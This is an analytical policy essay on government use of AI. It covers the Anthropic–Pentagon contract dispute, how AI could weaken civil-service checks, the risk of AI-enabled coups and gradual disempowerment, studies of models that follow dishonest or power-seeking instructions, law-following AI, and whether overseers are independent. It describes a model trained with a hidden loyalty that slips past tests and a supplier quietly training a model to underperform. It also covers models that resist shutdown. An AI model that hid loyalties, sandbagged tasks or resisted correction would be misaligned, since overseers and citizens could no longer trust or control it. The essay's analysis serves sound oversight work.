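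On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. If both current rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its information systems but cannot stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

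### The case against a supplier's veto

Voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of a software company. A supplier that blocks a lawful use of AI that elected leaders want substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential military AI reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit.

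The concern has some basis in the negotiations. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a military officer with ten minutes to respond to an attack would not want to have to call a supplier first.

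A general right for suppliers to limit how governments use their models would protect Anthropic, but it would also protect suppliers with different politics. Suppose the Housing Support Agency's supplier believes that rent allowances waste public money, and its contract lets the agency use the model to find overpayments but not underpayments. Many people who admire Anthropic's stand would think this supplier should not interfere with an allowance the legislature created.

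### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic responds that declining to provide a service is different from controlling the customer. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He also said that the company based the restrictions on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. A supplier that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose should be able to say so and refuse to sell it for that purpose.

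This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. An outsider can test whether a model reliably recognises targets, and the objection to weapons should disappear if a later model is reliable enough. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, since it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But much of that objection was moral and political, and would remain even if Claude made no mistakes.

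A supplier's refusal amounts to a veto only if the customer has no alternative. If Hegseth was right that the department had many other vendors, it could have bought a different model, and Anthropic had no veto. If Claude was irreplaceable, the concern about a veto was more serious, and the case for approving more suppliers was stronger. Hegseth's two threats in February imply different answers, since one treated Anthropic as essential and the other treated it as a danger. Lin thought these positions were inconsistent. The inconsistency probably matters less than Michael's email, because a government would have good reason to be alarmed by a supplier that is both essential and unreliable.

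A supplier can also do less to protect the public when the government has alternatives. Suppose a government wants a model for an abusive purpose and can approach five suppliers, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 33%. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, since a company that sees a competitor lose its government business may become less willing to refuse. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could cost 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue. The government could also run a model whose developer has published the weights.

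A supplier may be more useful for alerting the public than for stopping a government. Because Anthropic refused openly, the public learned that the department wanted to remove contractual limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Lin's ruling protects such speech from retaliation but does not entitle a supplier to keep its contracts, and the D.C. Circuit allowed the department to exclude Anthropic for refusing its terms. If a company refused privately, it would not alert the public, and the department could turn to another supplier.

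### Judging what is lawful and what is safe

Each side had a stake in the question it wanted to decide. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the executive that wants to use the model also makes the first decision about whether the law allows it. Often that decision is also the last, because people can rarely challenge surveillance they do not know about. The Dutch government, for example, did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because an army cannot ask a court to approve every operation in advance. But the clause provides no way for an outsider to check the executive's reading of the law.

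The overlap in the supply chain designation was easier to avoid. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. Instead, Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, so one party to a commercial dispute assessed the risk posed by the other. He said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risk assessments because of its expertise. The department had good reason to consult him for that expertise, but it could probably have had the intelligence official make the assessment with little difficulty. Michael did not say that this official was unavailable.

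Anthropic was also judging its own product. When it says that Claude is unfit for a use that a customer would pay for, it gives up revenue, which makes the statement more credible than an assurance of safety. But the company can gain in other ways, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. Anthropic also said that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", and such a commitment can be a conflict of interest too, as in *Pinochet*.

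Outside checks matter more for the uses that Anthropic permits and earns money from, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, because overestimating their safety would bring the company revenue. The department and cloud companies test each version of Claude Gov without Anthropic's supervision, which reduces this conflict of interest, though the department is then judging a tool it wants to use. People harmed by a failure may want to hold the supplier responsible, as the claimants in *Cahoo* tried to do, but someone injured by a secret military system might never learn which company supplied it.

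An independent test could settle part of the disagreement about weapons, because neither the company nor the department would have to rely on the other's claims about reliability. Suppose testers show a model 10,000 recorded scenes of civilians and it identifies a military target in 1% of them. That would be 100 possible attacks on civilians. The company and the department would still have to decide whether 100 errors were acceptable, or whether human soldiers' record should be the standard.

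The legislature should decide questions like these, because it answers to voters and does not sell the model or command the people who use it. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view of police data analysis when it required legislators to set the essential limits themselves. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is in effect a request for a new law. In a brief to the D.C. Circuit, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) addressed the breadth of government data collection and AI surveillance, the kind of evidence legislators would need to weigh.

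Legislatures can be slow, however, and a majority may choose rules that give little protection. If Congress expressly authorised mass surveillance with AI, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up, though it could still decline to take part. Bills to regulate developers would not necessarily settle what the military may do with their models. Congress also needs information, and Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical notices that did not discuss any less intrusive measures.

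Until a legislature acts, it is better for a supplier to set its limits in contract terms than through hidden training. The department could read Anthropic's two restrictions, dispute them and switch suppliers, and the public could learn what the dispute was about. If Anthropic had instead trained Claude to give slightly worse answers on surveillance tasks, the department might have kept using it without knowing that anything was wrong.

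## How government AI could concentrate power

Civil servants can refuse to cooperate with a government, and a civil service is usually harder to replace than a supplier. A lawyer can decline to approve an order, an engineer can put an objection in writing, and a clerk can call a journalist. If AI takes over enough of their work, a leader who wants to act unlawfully will have fewer people to persuade.

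### Michaels's three rivals

Jon Michaels, an American law professor, argues in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* that the agencies of the 1930s and 1940s upset the balance among the president, Congress and the courts, because each agency could write rules, enforce them and decide disputes. He says Congress and the courts then built a second set of checks inside the agencies. A permanent civil service and "civil society" check the agency heads, whom the president appoints. Civil society here means the people and organisations that take part in an agency's procedures, for instance by commenting on proposed rules.

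Michaels worries most about agency heads, who usually share the president's aims and feel the same pressure to get results before the term ends. Following a statute's procedures takes time and gives opponents notice, so agency heads are constantly tempted to skip them.

Civil servants are in a good position to object. An agency head needs more than a handful of appointees to research a rule, draft it and run the resulting programme. The staff who do that work also have professional standards as biologists, lawyers or engineers. Federal law forbids punishing a civil servant for refusing an order to break the law, although that protection is weaker if the president can dismiss people at will. Around 1887, civil servants made up little more than a tenth of the federal workforce, and even they had no real job security. By the end of Truman's presidency in 1953, they made up more than nine-tenths,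 and nearly all had job security.

Career staff seldom have a veto. Michaels cites a 2005 report by Congress's audit office on the Food and Drug Administration, whose leaders overruled career staff and refused to allow over-the-counter sales of an emergency contraceptive. The staff's recommendation still stayed on the record. Judges often examine a decision more closely when career staff opposed it, so even an unsuccessful objection can help someone who later challenges the decision in court.

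### The robo-bureaucrat

A lawyer at California's public employment board applied this theory to AI early in the Covid-19 pandemic, in *Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers*. The essay's main point is that an agency's leaders decide what its software does and can reprogram or replace it if they dislike the results. They can't do that to a tenured civil servant, at least not quickly.

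The software also changes how the remaining staff behave. Michigan hoped its MiDAS fraud system would replace about 400 state workers. An employee who knows her agency is considering a similar system for her own job has a reason not to challenge her managers. Her union probably can't help much, because American federal labour law lets managers decide how to assign work. The software also weakens Michaels's third rival, the public, because people find it harder to object to a decision that nobody can explain.

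The essay proposes that Congress require agencies to bargain with unions before adopting AI decision systems. A union could ask for test results, or propose that software choose which employers to inspect while human inspectors decide whether they broke the law. If the two sides could not agree, the process might take more than a year. A panel of presidential appointees would then decide, and nobody could appeal its decision on the merits, so the process is a poor safeguard against a president who wants the system. A union's first duty is also to protect its members' jobs, so it might oppose a harmless mail-sorting program more strongly than a dangerous system that threatens no jobs. The proposal's main benefit is probably that people outside the agency's leadership would see the plans before the system went into use.

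### The argument from obedience

The general worry about AI and concentrated power goes beyond American agencies. It can be set out as follows.

Premise 1: A leader who wants to act unlawfully needs many people to carry out the orders.

Premise 2: Some of those people will refuse, delay or tell an outsider.

Premise 3: AI can do their work instead.

Premise 4: The AI obeys whoever configures it.

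Conclusion: A leader with such AI faces one check fewer.

Premise 1 is most plausible for large abuses. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and that other workers can make a coup less profitable by resisting it.

Small abuses need fewer people to cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine. The pharmacist believes the note, so nobody refuses, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. But the warden has to worry about a lawsuit, and the prisoner can probably get compensation. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, since the main American civil rights statute allows claims only against a "person" and the state may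 be immune. So AI could remove the fear of punishment even in cases where no one would have refused to help.

Premise 2 can hold even if most officials would go along with an unlawful order. Suppose the order has to pass through ten officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or alerting someone outside. The chance that all ten go along is only about 35%. If ten copies of one model do the same jobs, they will tend to respond in the same way, so a model with the same 10% chance might let the order through almost 90% of the time. Real officials don't act independently either. They share a boss and can see what happened to the last person who objected, so the human check is weaker than in this example.

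Premise 3 is more true of paperwork than of force. A language model can draft 50,000 eviction notices in an afternoon, but someone still has to enforce them. As long as humans do that work, a leader has to worry about whether bailiffs and soldiers will obey. Autonomous weapons would weaken this last check, which is one reason the restriction Anthropic kept in its military contract matters beyond that dispute.

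Premise 4 is the most doubtful. A supplier's training choices limit what a minister can get a model to do, unless the government trains its own model or gets the supplier to remove built-in refusals. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further, denying that the most advanced systems are only instruments and treating them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. If this is right, a leader who replaces officials with AI may not gain all the power that the officials lose, but citizens who relied on those officials to object would still lose that protection.

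### Coups and slower routes to the same place

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three factors that raise the risk of a small group using advanced AI to seize power.

One way government AI could concentrate power is by being loyal to particular leaders rather than to the law or the institution. A defence ministry might replace staff officers with AI agents that take orders from the minister and are not instructed to check whether those orders are legal. This could be done openly, and it might look like an ordinary effort to improve efficiency.

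Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, making it serve one person's interests while behaving normally in tests. A developer's chief executive, a foreign intelligence service or a single engineer might do this. If the developer does all the testing, whoever planted the loyalty may be able to choose tests that miss it.

The last risk factor is exclusive access. If a president's office had a much more capable model than anyone else for six months, it could use the model to plan operations or find weaknesses in computer systems. The courts, the legislature and the opposition would have no comparable model to help them work out what was happening.

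All of this is easier when one person holds several roles. A minister who directs the ministry's agents, appoints the people who test them and keeps their logs has little reason to fear discovery. If the legislature's auditors could read the same logs, the agents might be just as obedient, but the minister would be much more likely to be caught.

People can lose power without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. A government that antagonises its security forces too much, or the families they come from, risks being overthrown.

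Governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to share power. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put many more countries in a similar position. Suppose a state gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and contributions from workers. If AI does most of the work and that share falls to 10%, a general strike or a loss of public goodwill would cost the treasury much less.

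Power could become concentrated through steps that are each sensible on their own. No one needs to plot it, so catching plotters would not prevent it. A tax office automates to save money, an army automates because a rival has, and a minister prefers software because it doesn't form factions or take bribes. Elections may continue throughout, and citizens might even get faster services and less crime, while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

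*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this prediction and other gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose influence. The objection seems fair, because states would go on needing people for longer if mass unemployment led to unrest or an economic slump stopped the building of data centres. The oil comparison is also loose, since Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy. The thesis is best read as a warning about incentives, and it does not reliably predict when they would take effect.

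### How often people and models obey

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on this question. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would see ten die rolls and report them. The writer earned one cent per point reported. Honest reports were worth 35 cents, and reporting all sixes was worth 60. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to language models. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

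In the main comparison of models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of the instructions to be completely dishonest, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. In a second experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. Human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions across the two experiments, while the models followed about 95% in the first, a dice game, and 60% in the second.

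Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. The three newer models still usually cheated at dice after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the writer's own instructions. A leader giving an unlawful order is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it, so somebody else would need the power to add one.

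Another of their findings may matter more for government. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. When they set a machine's goal with a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. They could benefit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. An agency head could similarly tell a system to maximise recovered overpayments and never issue an unlawful order that anybody could refuse. Officials running Robodebt were in effect given the same goal through its savings target.

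These results don't show how often civil servants would disobey. The human agents stood to lose at most 50 cents, whereas an official may lose a career, so the experiment probably overstates how willing people would be to disobey at work. But cheating at dice is trivial, and an official might resist an order to imprison someone much more firmly. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now well behind the leading systems.

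*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 newer American and Chinese models with 576 requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. The models refused 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 24% of requests to take it from another party. They refused 14% of requests to take power from a single person and 41% of requests to take it from a whole society. They also refused requests set in government more often than average.

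This is some evidence against Premise 4, since a perfectly obedient model would comply no matter who lost power. But the models still gave some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Many requests to take power are legitimate. An opposition party asking for help to win an election wants to take power from the government, and refusing would protect whoever already holds office. The requests in the test did not specify a method, lawful or unlawful, so the refusal rates don't measure how often a model would carry out an illegal order.

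The differences between models may matter more than the averages, because a leader who can choose among suppliers needs only one obedient model. The most compliant model refused 1% of the power-related requests, and the least compliant refused 35%.

An agency can't tell much about how a model will act by asking about its politics. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models and found that all of them agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in questionnaires but showed such attitudes much less in realistic tasks. To find out whether its system would help with an unlawful detention, an agency should test it on the paperwork for one.

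### How good a check civil servants really are

Officials also obstruct lawful orders. Suppose voters elect a government that promises to raise the Housing Support Agency's allowances by 10%, and senior staff who dislike the policy delay it for a year. If 200,000 households receive $500 a month, they lose $120 million that the legislature meant them to have. An AI system that made the change on the first day would serve democracy better than those officials did.

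Michaels concedes that civil servants sometimes fail to act impartially or professionally, and some of the scholars he cites regard the unelected bureaucracy as the most dangerous part of government. He answers that agency heads and their staff can restrain each other. That is reasonable, but it means a government should want to keep only the kind of disobedience that protects the public, such as refusing to forge a document, and not the kind where staff quietly lose a file because they dislike an election result. Officials who do the latter will often say, and perhaps believe, that they are protecting the public.

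Historically, too, government staff have not always refused to do harm. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideologies have driven people to commit murder and even genocide, and the governments responsible had enough human staff to carry out these crimes. The public failures described earlier are milder, but even without obedient AI, officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt and took part in Michigan's false findings of fraud.

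In the Post Office, Robodebt and Dutch cases, insiders wrote warnings that investigators eventually found. If software had done those insiders' jobs without being instructed to look for legal problems, there might have been no such warnings to find. The argument from obedience is therefore stronger if the check in Premise 2 is mainly disclosure, with outright refusal as a rarer and more dramatic form of it.

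AI may leave better evidence than people do, as Köbis and colleagues mention briefly. A minister can give an official a hint in a corridor, but has to give a software agent an instruction that a computer can store. If the agency keeps the instruction, the model and the case file, an investigator can replay what happened. This could deter a careful minister more than the remote chance that a clerk will talk. It works only if the minister cannot delete the logs and somebody outside knows there is a reason to read them, because a log can't alert a journalist as a clerk could.

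Governments don't run on a single AI system. American agencies have thousands of uses of AI, with systems from many suppliers, so a plotter who corrupted the tax office's model would still have to deal with the army's. This diversity offers real protection against a hidden loyalty in one product, but it protects less well against an open order from the top, because a president can tell every agency to buy the same model or put the same clause in every contract. Products from different suppliers may also rest on one underlying model, in which case an agency with five suppliers could still have a single point of failure.

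### Models that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to rebuild the check inside the software, using AI agents that serve their principals "only within the bounds of the law" and refuse illegal orders even when breaking the law would help the person giving them. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman", which follows the law only when getting caught would harm its principal too much. Under their proposal, the law would bar AI henchmen from sensitive government jobs, much as it bars some people with criminal records.

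They prefer this to keeping AI out of government altogether, which would deny citizens faster services. Officials may also need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI that works too fast for people to follow.

The proposal turns the uniformity of software into an advantage. Ten copies of an obedient model are a weaker check on a minister than ten officials. But if the model reliably refuses to forge evidence, the copies are a stronger check than the officials, because a minister refused by one copy can't find another that will agree.

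Refusals also have drawbacks. Suppose an agency gives its agents 100,000 instructions a year, of which 100 are unlawful. The agents refuse 90 of the unlawful ones, but they also wrongly refuse 1% of the lawful ones, or 999. Only about 8% of the refusals are then correct, and the staff will soon treat them as a nuisance. If the agency head can override every refusal, the 90 correct ones achieve little. But if a lawyer outside the agency head's command spends an hour on each of the 1,089 refusals, the work takes about two-thirds of one person's year. An agency of this size can easily afford that, although an urgent payment might have to wait for the lawyer.

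### Who decides what is unlawful

A model that refuses unlawful orders needs a way to identify them. It could read the statutes and rely on its own interpretation, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might lead to very unorthodox conclusions. A government whose agents all acted on an eccentric theory of the constitution would be in serious trouble.

The model could instead predict what a court would decide. This ties it to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive are never tested in court, so the model may have no rulings to work from. The prediction also has to exclude some things that affect verdicts. An agent should not conclude that a burglary is lawful because the president would pardon the burglar, or because it could hide the evidence.

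In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, normally through lawyers in the Department of Justice. If the model must follow those interpretations, it will stop a rogue prison warden but not a rogue president, who can first have the order declared lawful. The president would then be judging his own case, and the software would enforce his judgment. If the model may depart from the president's interpretation, Congress will have limited a power that presidents regard as theirs. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Constitution would allow that.

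Giving judges the final word also concentrates power. If one trial judge could change how every government agent reads a statute, a single mistake would affect all of them at once, and people would have a strong motive to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending these disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country, similar to the three-judge panels that hear some American election cases. This would make it harder to pick a friendly judge, but a panel would be too slow when an agent must decide immediately whether to carry out an order.

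Scholars have not settled these questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty of them without trying to state a consensus. A modest version of law-following AI seems workable. No serious legal theory permits an official to forge a medical note or destroy evidence that a court has ordered the agency to keep. A model could refuse a short list of such acts, whatever the president's lawyers wrote, and refer harder questions to people. That would leave many abuses untouched, but it would cover some of the worst without relying on software to interpret the constitution.

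Even an AI agent that followed the law perfectly would allow whatever the law allows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and lawmakers wrote the existing rules with people in mind. One example is reading lawfully purchased location records in bulk. A ruler with a legislative majority can also change the law. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be entirely lawful.

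According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A human official who thinks a deportation rule is cruel may look for an exception or work slowly. An AI agent that strictly follows the law would apply the rule to everyone within a day. Some people will see this as an improvement because they think unelected officials should not soften laws that the legislature passed. That argument is weaker if the legislature has stopped holding fair elections.

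Refusing bad orders can also conflict with accepting correction. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested whether users could exploit twelve models and whether users could stop them. Seven followed the user's instructions in both tests, so they were easy to stop but also easy to exploit. About two followed them in neither test. A government should want a model that declines to forge the note and still shuts down when told to. One way to get closer to this is to let the model refuse to help but do nothing else to resist. If it refuses to draft an unlawful notice, an official can still write the notice herself and answer for it, but not if the model locks her out of the file.

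## What makes an overseer independent

A lawyer who reviews a model's refusals or an auditor who reads the logs can restrain a minister only if the minister cannot dictate the answer. Laws and policies often call such people "independent" without saying whom they are independent of. Under OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the independent reviewer still works for the agency that wants to use the system.

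### Six tests

Suppose the legislature creates an inspector to check the Housing Support Agency's risk score. Who appoints the inspector matters, because a minister who picks someone who already supports the score will never need to pressure them. Requiring the legislature's consent to the appointment helps, though less so if the minister's party controls the legislature.

An inspector's independence also depends on who can remove them. If the minister can do so at will, the inspector has a reason to soften a critical report, even if the minister never mentions dismissal. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, takes away most of that pressure, but an inspector who hopes for a second term may still want to please whoever grants it.

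An overseer's independence also depends on who pays for it. If the inspector's office has $2 million a year and a thorough examination costs $100,000, it can examine 20 systems a year. A minister who controls the budget can cut that number to ten by halving the budget, without dismissing anyone or changing any law. An auditor whom the agency hires for each job may lose the next contract if they write a harsh report.

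The inspector's access to evidence is just as important. The departments behind Robodebt could mislead the Ombudsman because they controlled the documents. An inspector needs to be able to take the case files, the logs and the exact version of the model without the agency choosing what to hand over.

The inspector also needs the skill to judge this evidence. An office with three lawyers and no statistician might read the agency's test report without noticing that the agency had counted repayments as proof of debt. People with the skill to notice are expensive to hire, and some will have worked for the supplier or will hope to work there.

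The last test is whether the inspector can stop the system or only recommend that someone else stop it. A public recommendation sometimes works, but an agency can wait for the publicity to pass. The power to stop a system also has a drawback if it takes the form of approval before launch, because an inspector who approves the score in January is partly judging their own decision when a tenant complains about it in June.

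A high mark on one test doesn't make up for a low mark on another. An inspector with a 14-year term but no access to the logs has job security but doesn't know what the system did.

### Checkers who make the same mistakes

An overseer who passes all six tests may still add little if they miss the same faults as the agency's own testers. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the faults in a system, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0, knowing that one checker missed a fault says nothing about whether the other did. When *r* is 1, they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

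p² + r·p(1−p)

If each checker misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% of faults when *r* is 0, 12% when *r* is 0.5 and 20% when *r* is 1. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 200. The second catches 160 of those when *r* is 0, 80 when *r* is 0.5 and none when *r* is 1.

Sharing a test file is enough to raise the correlation between two checkers' misses, even if the checkers never speak to each other. Imagine that the score has 900 faults, and that 100 of them affect only tenants with irregular wages, whom the agency left out of its file. Neither the agency's checker nor an outside checker who uses the same file can find those 100. Each also misses a random 10% of the other 800, or 80 faults, so each misses 180 of the 900, or 20%. Both miss the 100 hidden faults and about eight of the others, or 12% of the total, which is the same result as a correlation of 0.5.

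Using the operator's model as the checker can be worse, because the model may repeat its own misreadings. If it always did, the correlation between the operator's and checker's errors would be 1, and the second check would catch none of them.

A less skilled checker with separate evidence can be more useful than a better one who relies on the agency's. If the agency's testers miss 20% of faults, and an outsider who draws their own sample of cases independently misses 30%, the two together miss only 6%. In the Horizon cases, Scotland's prosecutors were independent of the Post Office but relied on its evidence.

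### Removal after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

American law on who can remove an overseer changed on 29 June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Congress had allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that protection, reasoning that the FTC's work was not really executive. President Trump dismissed two commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of those faults. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

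In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases under them and sues for penalties. He held that because the Constitution gives this power to the president, the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it.

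A federal AI regulator with similar powers would almost certainly come under this ruling. Congress could give its members long terms and require them to be experts, but the president could still dismiss them for blocking a system. The president could also use the regulator's powers against private developers. Justice Gorsuch thought Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether the FTC can keep its powers without its commissioners' protection from removal. A legislature designing a new regulator would be wise to settle that question in the statute.

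An office that only tests government models and publishes its findings has a better chance of keeping some protection. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. He noted that Congress also chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, neither of which exercises executive power. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion leaves room for agencies that belong to the legislative branch. But Roberts expressly declined to say where executive power ends, so nobody can be sure that a testing office would qualify.

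Another exception may rest on history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, five Supreme Court justices let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while she contested her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. The president had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. The Court also held that Congress may protect the bank's governors from removal without cause, because the first national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also free of presidential control.

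The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for founding-era precedents in future cases. That would make it harder to justify protecting an AI overseer from removal. The closest official in the early republic was probably the Comptroller of the Treasury, who checked the government's accounts, and Roberts observes that Madison wanted the president to be able to remove him.

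The exception also looks hard to defend in principle. Justice Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and Justice Sotomayor, quoted in Good Authority, called the central bank's treatment an "ad hoc historical exemption". A court could extend the exception to other bodies that need public trust, or limit it to monetary policy.

The Court also left open how far the president can dismiss more junior officials, who include most of the people who test an agency's software. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, rejected the argument that civil service protections usurp the president's power. Accepting it, he wrote, would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). In December another judge let a challenge to an immigration judge's dismissal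 proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026). An appeals court was due in the autumn to consider the dismissals of two more immigration judges (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*, 2026).

Congress can also limit a president's influence through Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose an AI board has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to approve a system. A president who dismissed the other two would leave a board that could approve nothing. That would deter the dismissals if agencies need approval before they use a system. But if agencies may use a system until the board objects, the president would benefit from a board that could not act.

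*Slaughter* rests on the federal Constitution's rules about the president, so an American state can still protect the overseer of its own systems if the state's constitution allows it.

### Inspectors general and Congress's auditors

Most large American agencies already have an inspector general, who audits the agency and investigates fraud and waste. At the largest ones, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. Inspectors general have a legal right to the agency's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. They report to Congress as well as to the agency head, but they cannot order an agency to stop using a system. At the Department of Homeland Security, the secretary can block an audit to protect sensitive matters, such as intelligence and undercover operations, but must tell Congress.

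The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, from the advocacy group American Oversight, describes how the administration dismissed more than a dozen of them less than a week into Trump's second term. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the dismissals broke the notice law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The rule can delay a dismissal and draw attention to it, but it can't prevent one.

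Congress's audit office, the GAO, is better protected because its head serves a single 15-year term and the president cannot remove him. The GAO has no power to stop anything, but it can still find basic weaknesses in what a department reports about itself. In a 2024 report, it found that DHS did not confirm whether the uses in its AI inventory were correctly described as AI.

| Test | Reviewer under M-25-21 | Inspector general at a large agency | GAO |
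|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The agency | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent |
| Who can remove | The agency | President, after notice to Congress | Congress |
| Who pays | The agency | Congress | Congress |
| What it may see | Mostly what the agency provides | Nearly all agency records, with some exceptions | Agency records, with some exceptions |
| Skill | Varies by agency | Strong in auditing, varies in AI | Strong in auditing, with some AI specialists |
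| Power to stop a system | None | None | None |

None of the three can switch anything off. The last two also depend on legislators, because the Senate has a role in appointments and Congress controls the money. Legislators may want an audit of an opponent's programme more than an audit of their own.

### Agencies that classify their own systems

M-25-21 leaves most decisions to the agency. It presumes that uses such as facial recognition by law enforcement, risk assessments of asylum seekers and the detection of benefit fraud are high-impact when their output is a principal basis for a decision. An official can take a use out of the category by giving a written explanation to the agency's own Chief AI Officer, who shows it to OMB only if OMB asks. The agency also has to publish a summary and justification. The Chief AI Officer can exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration from the minimum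 safeguards by certifying it. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

The officer can waive safeguards for only one system at a time and cannot delegate that power, and each waiver needs a new certification every year. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the duty to disclose waivers publicly was an addition to the Biden administration's rules. But an agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a system isn't high-impact.

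DHS has often exempted its own AI uses from the high-impact category. In January 2026, it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of those 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only address data, which is not a principal basis for any decision. Although an address isn't a reason to deport someone, officers need one to arrest a person at home.

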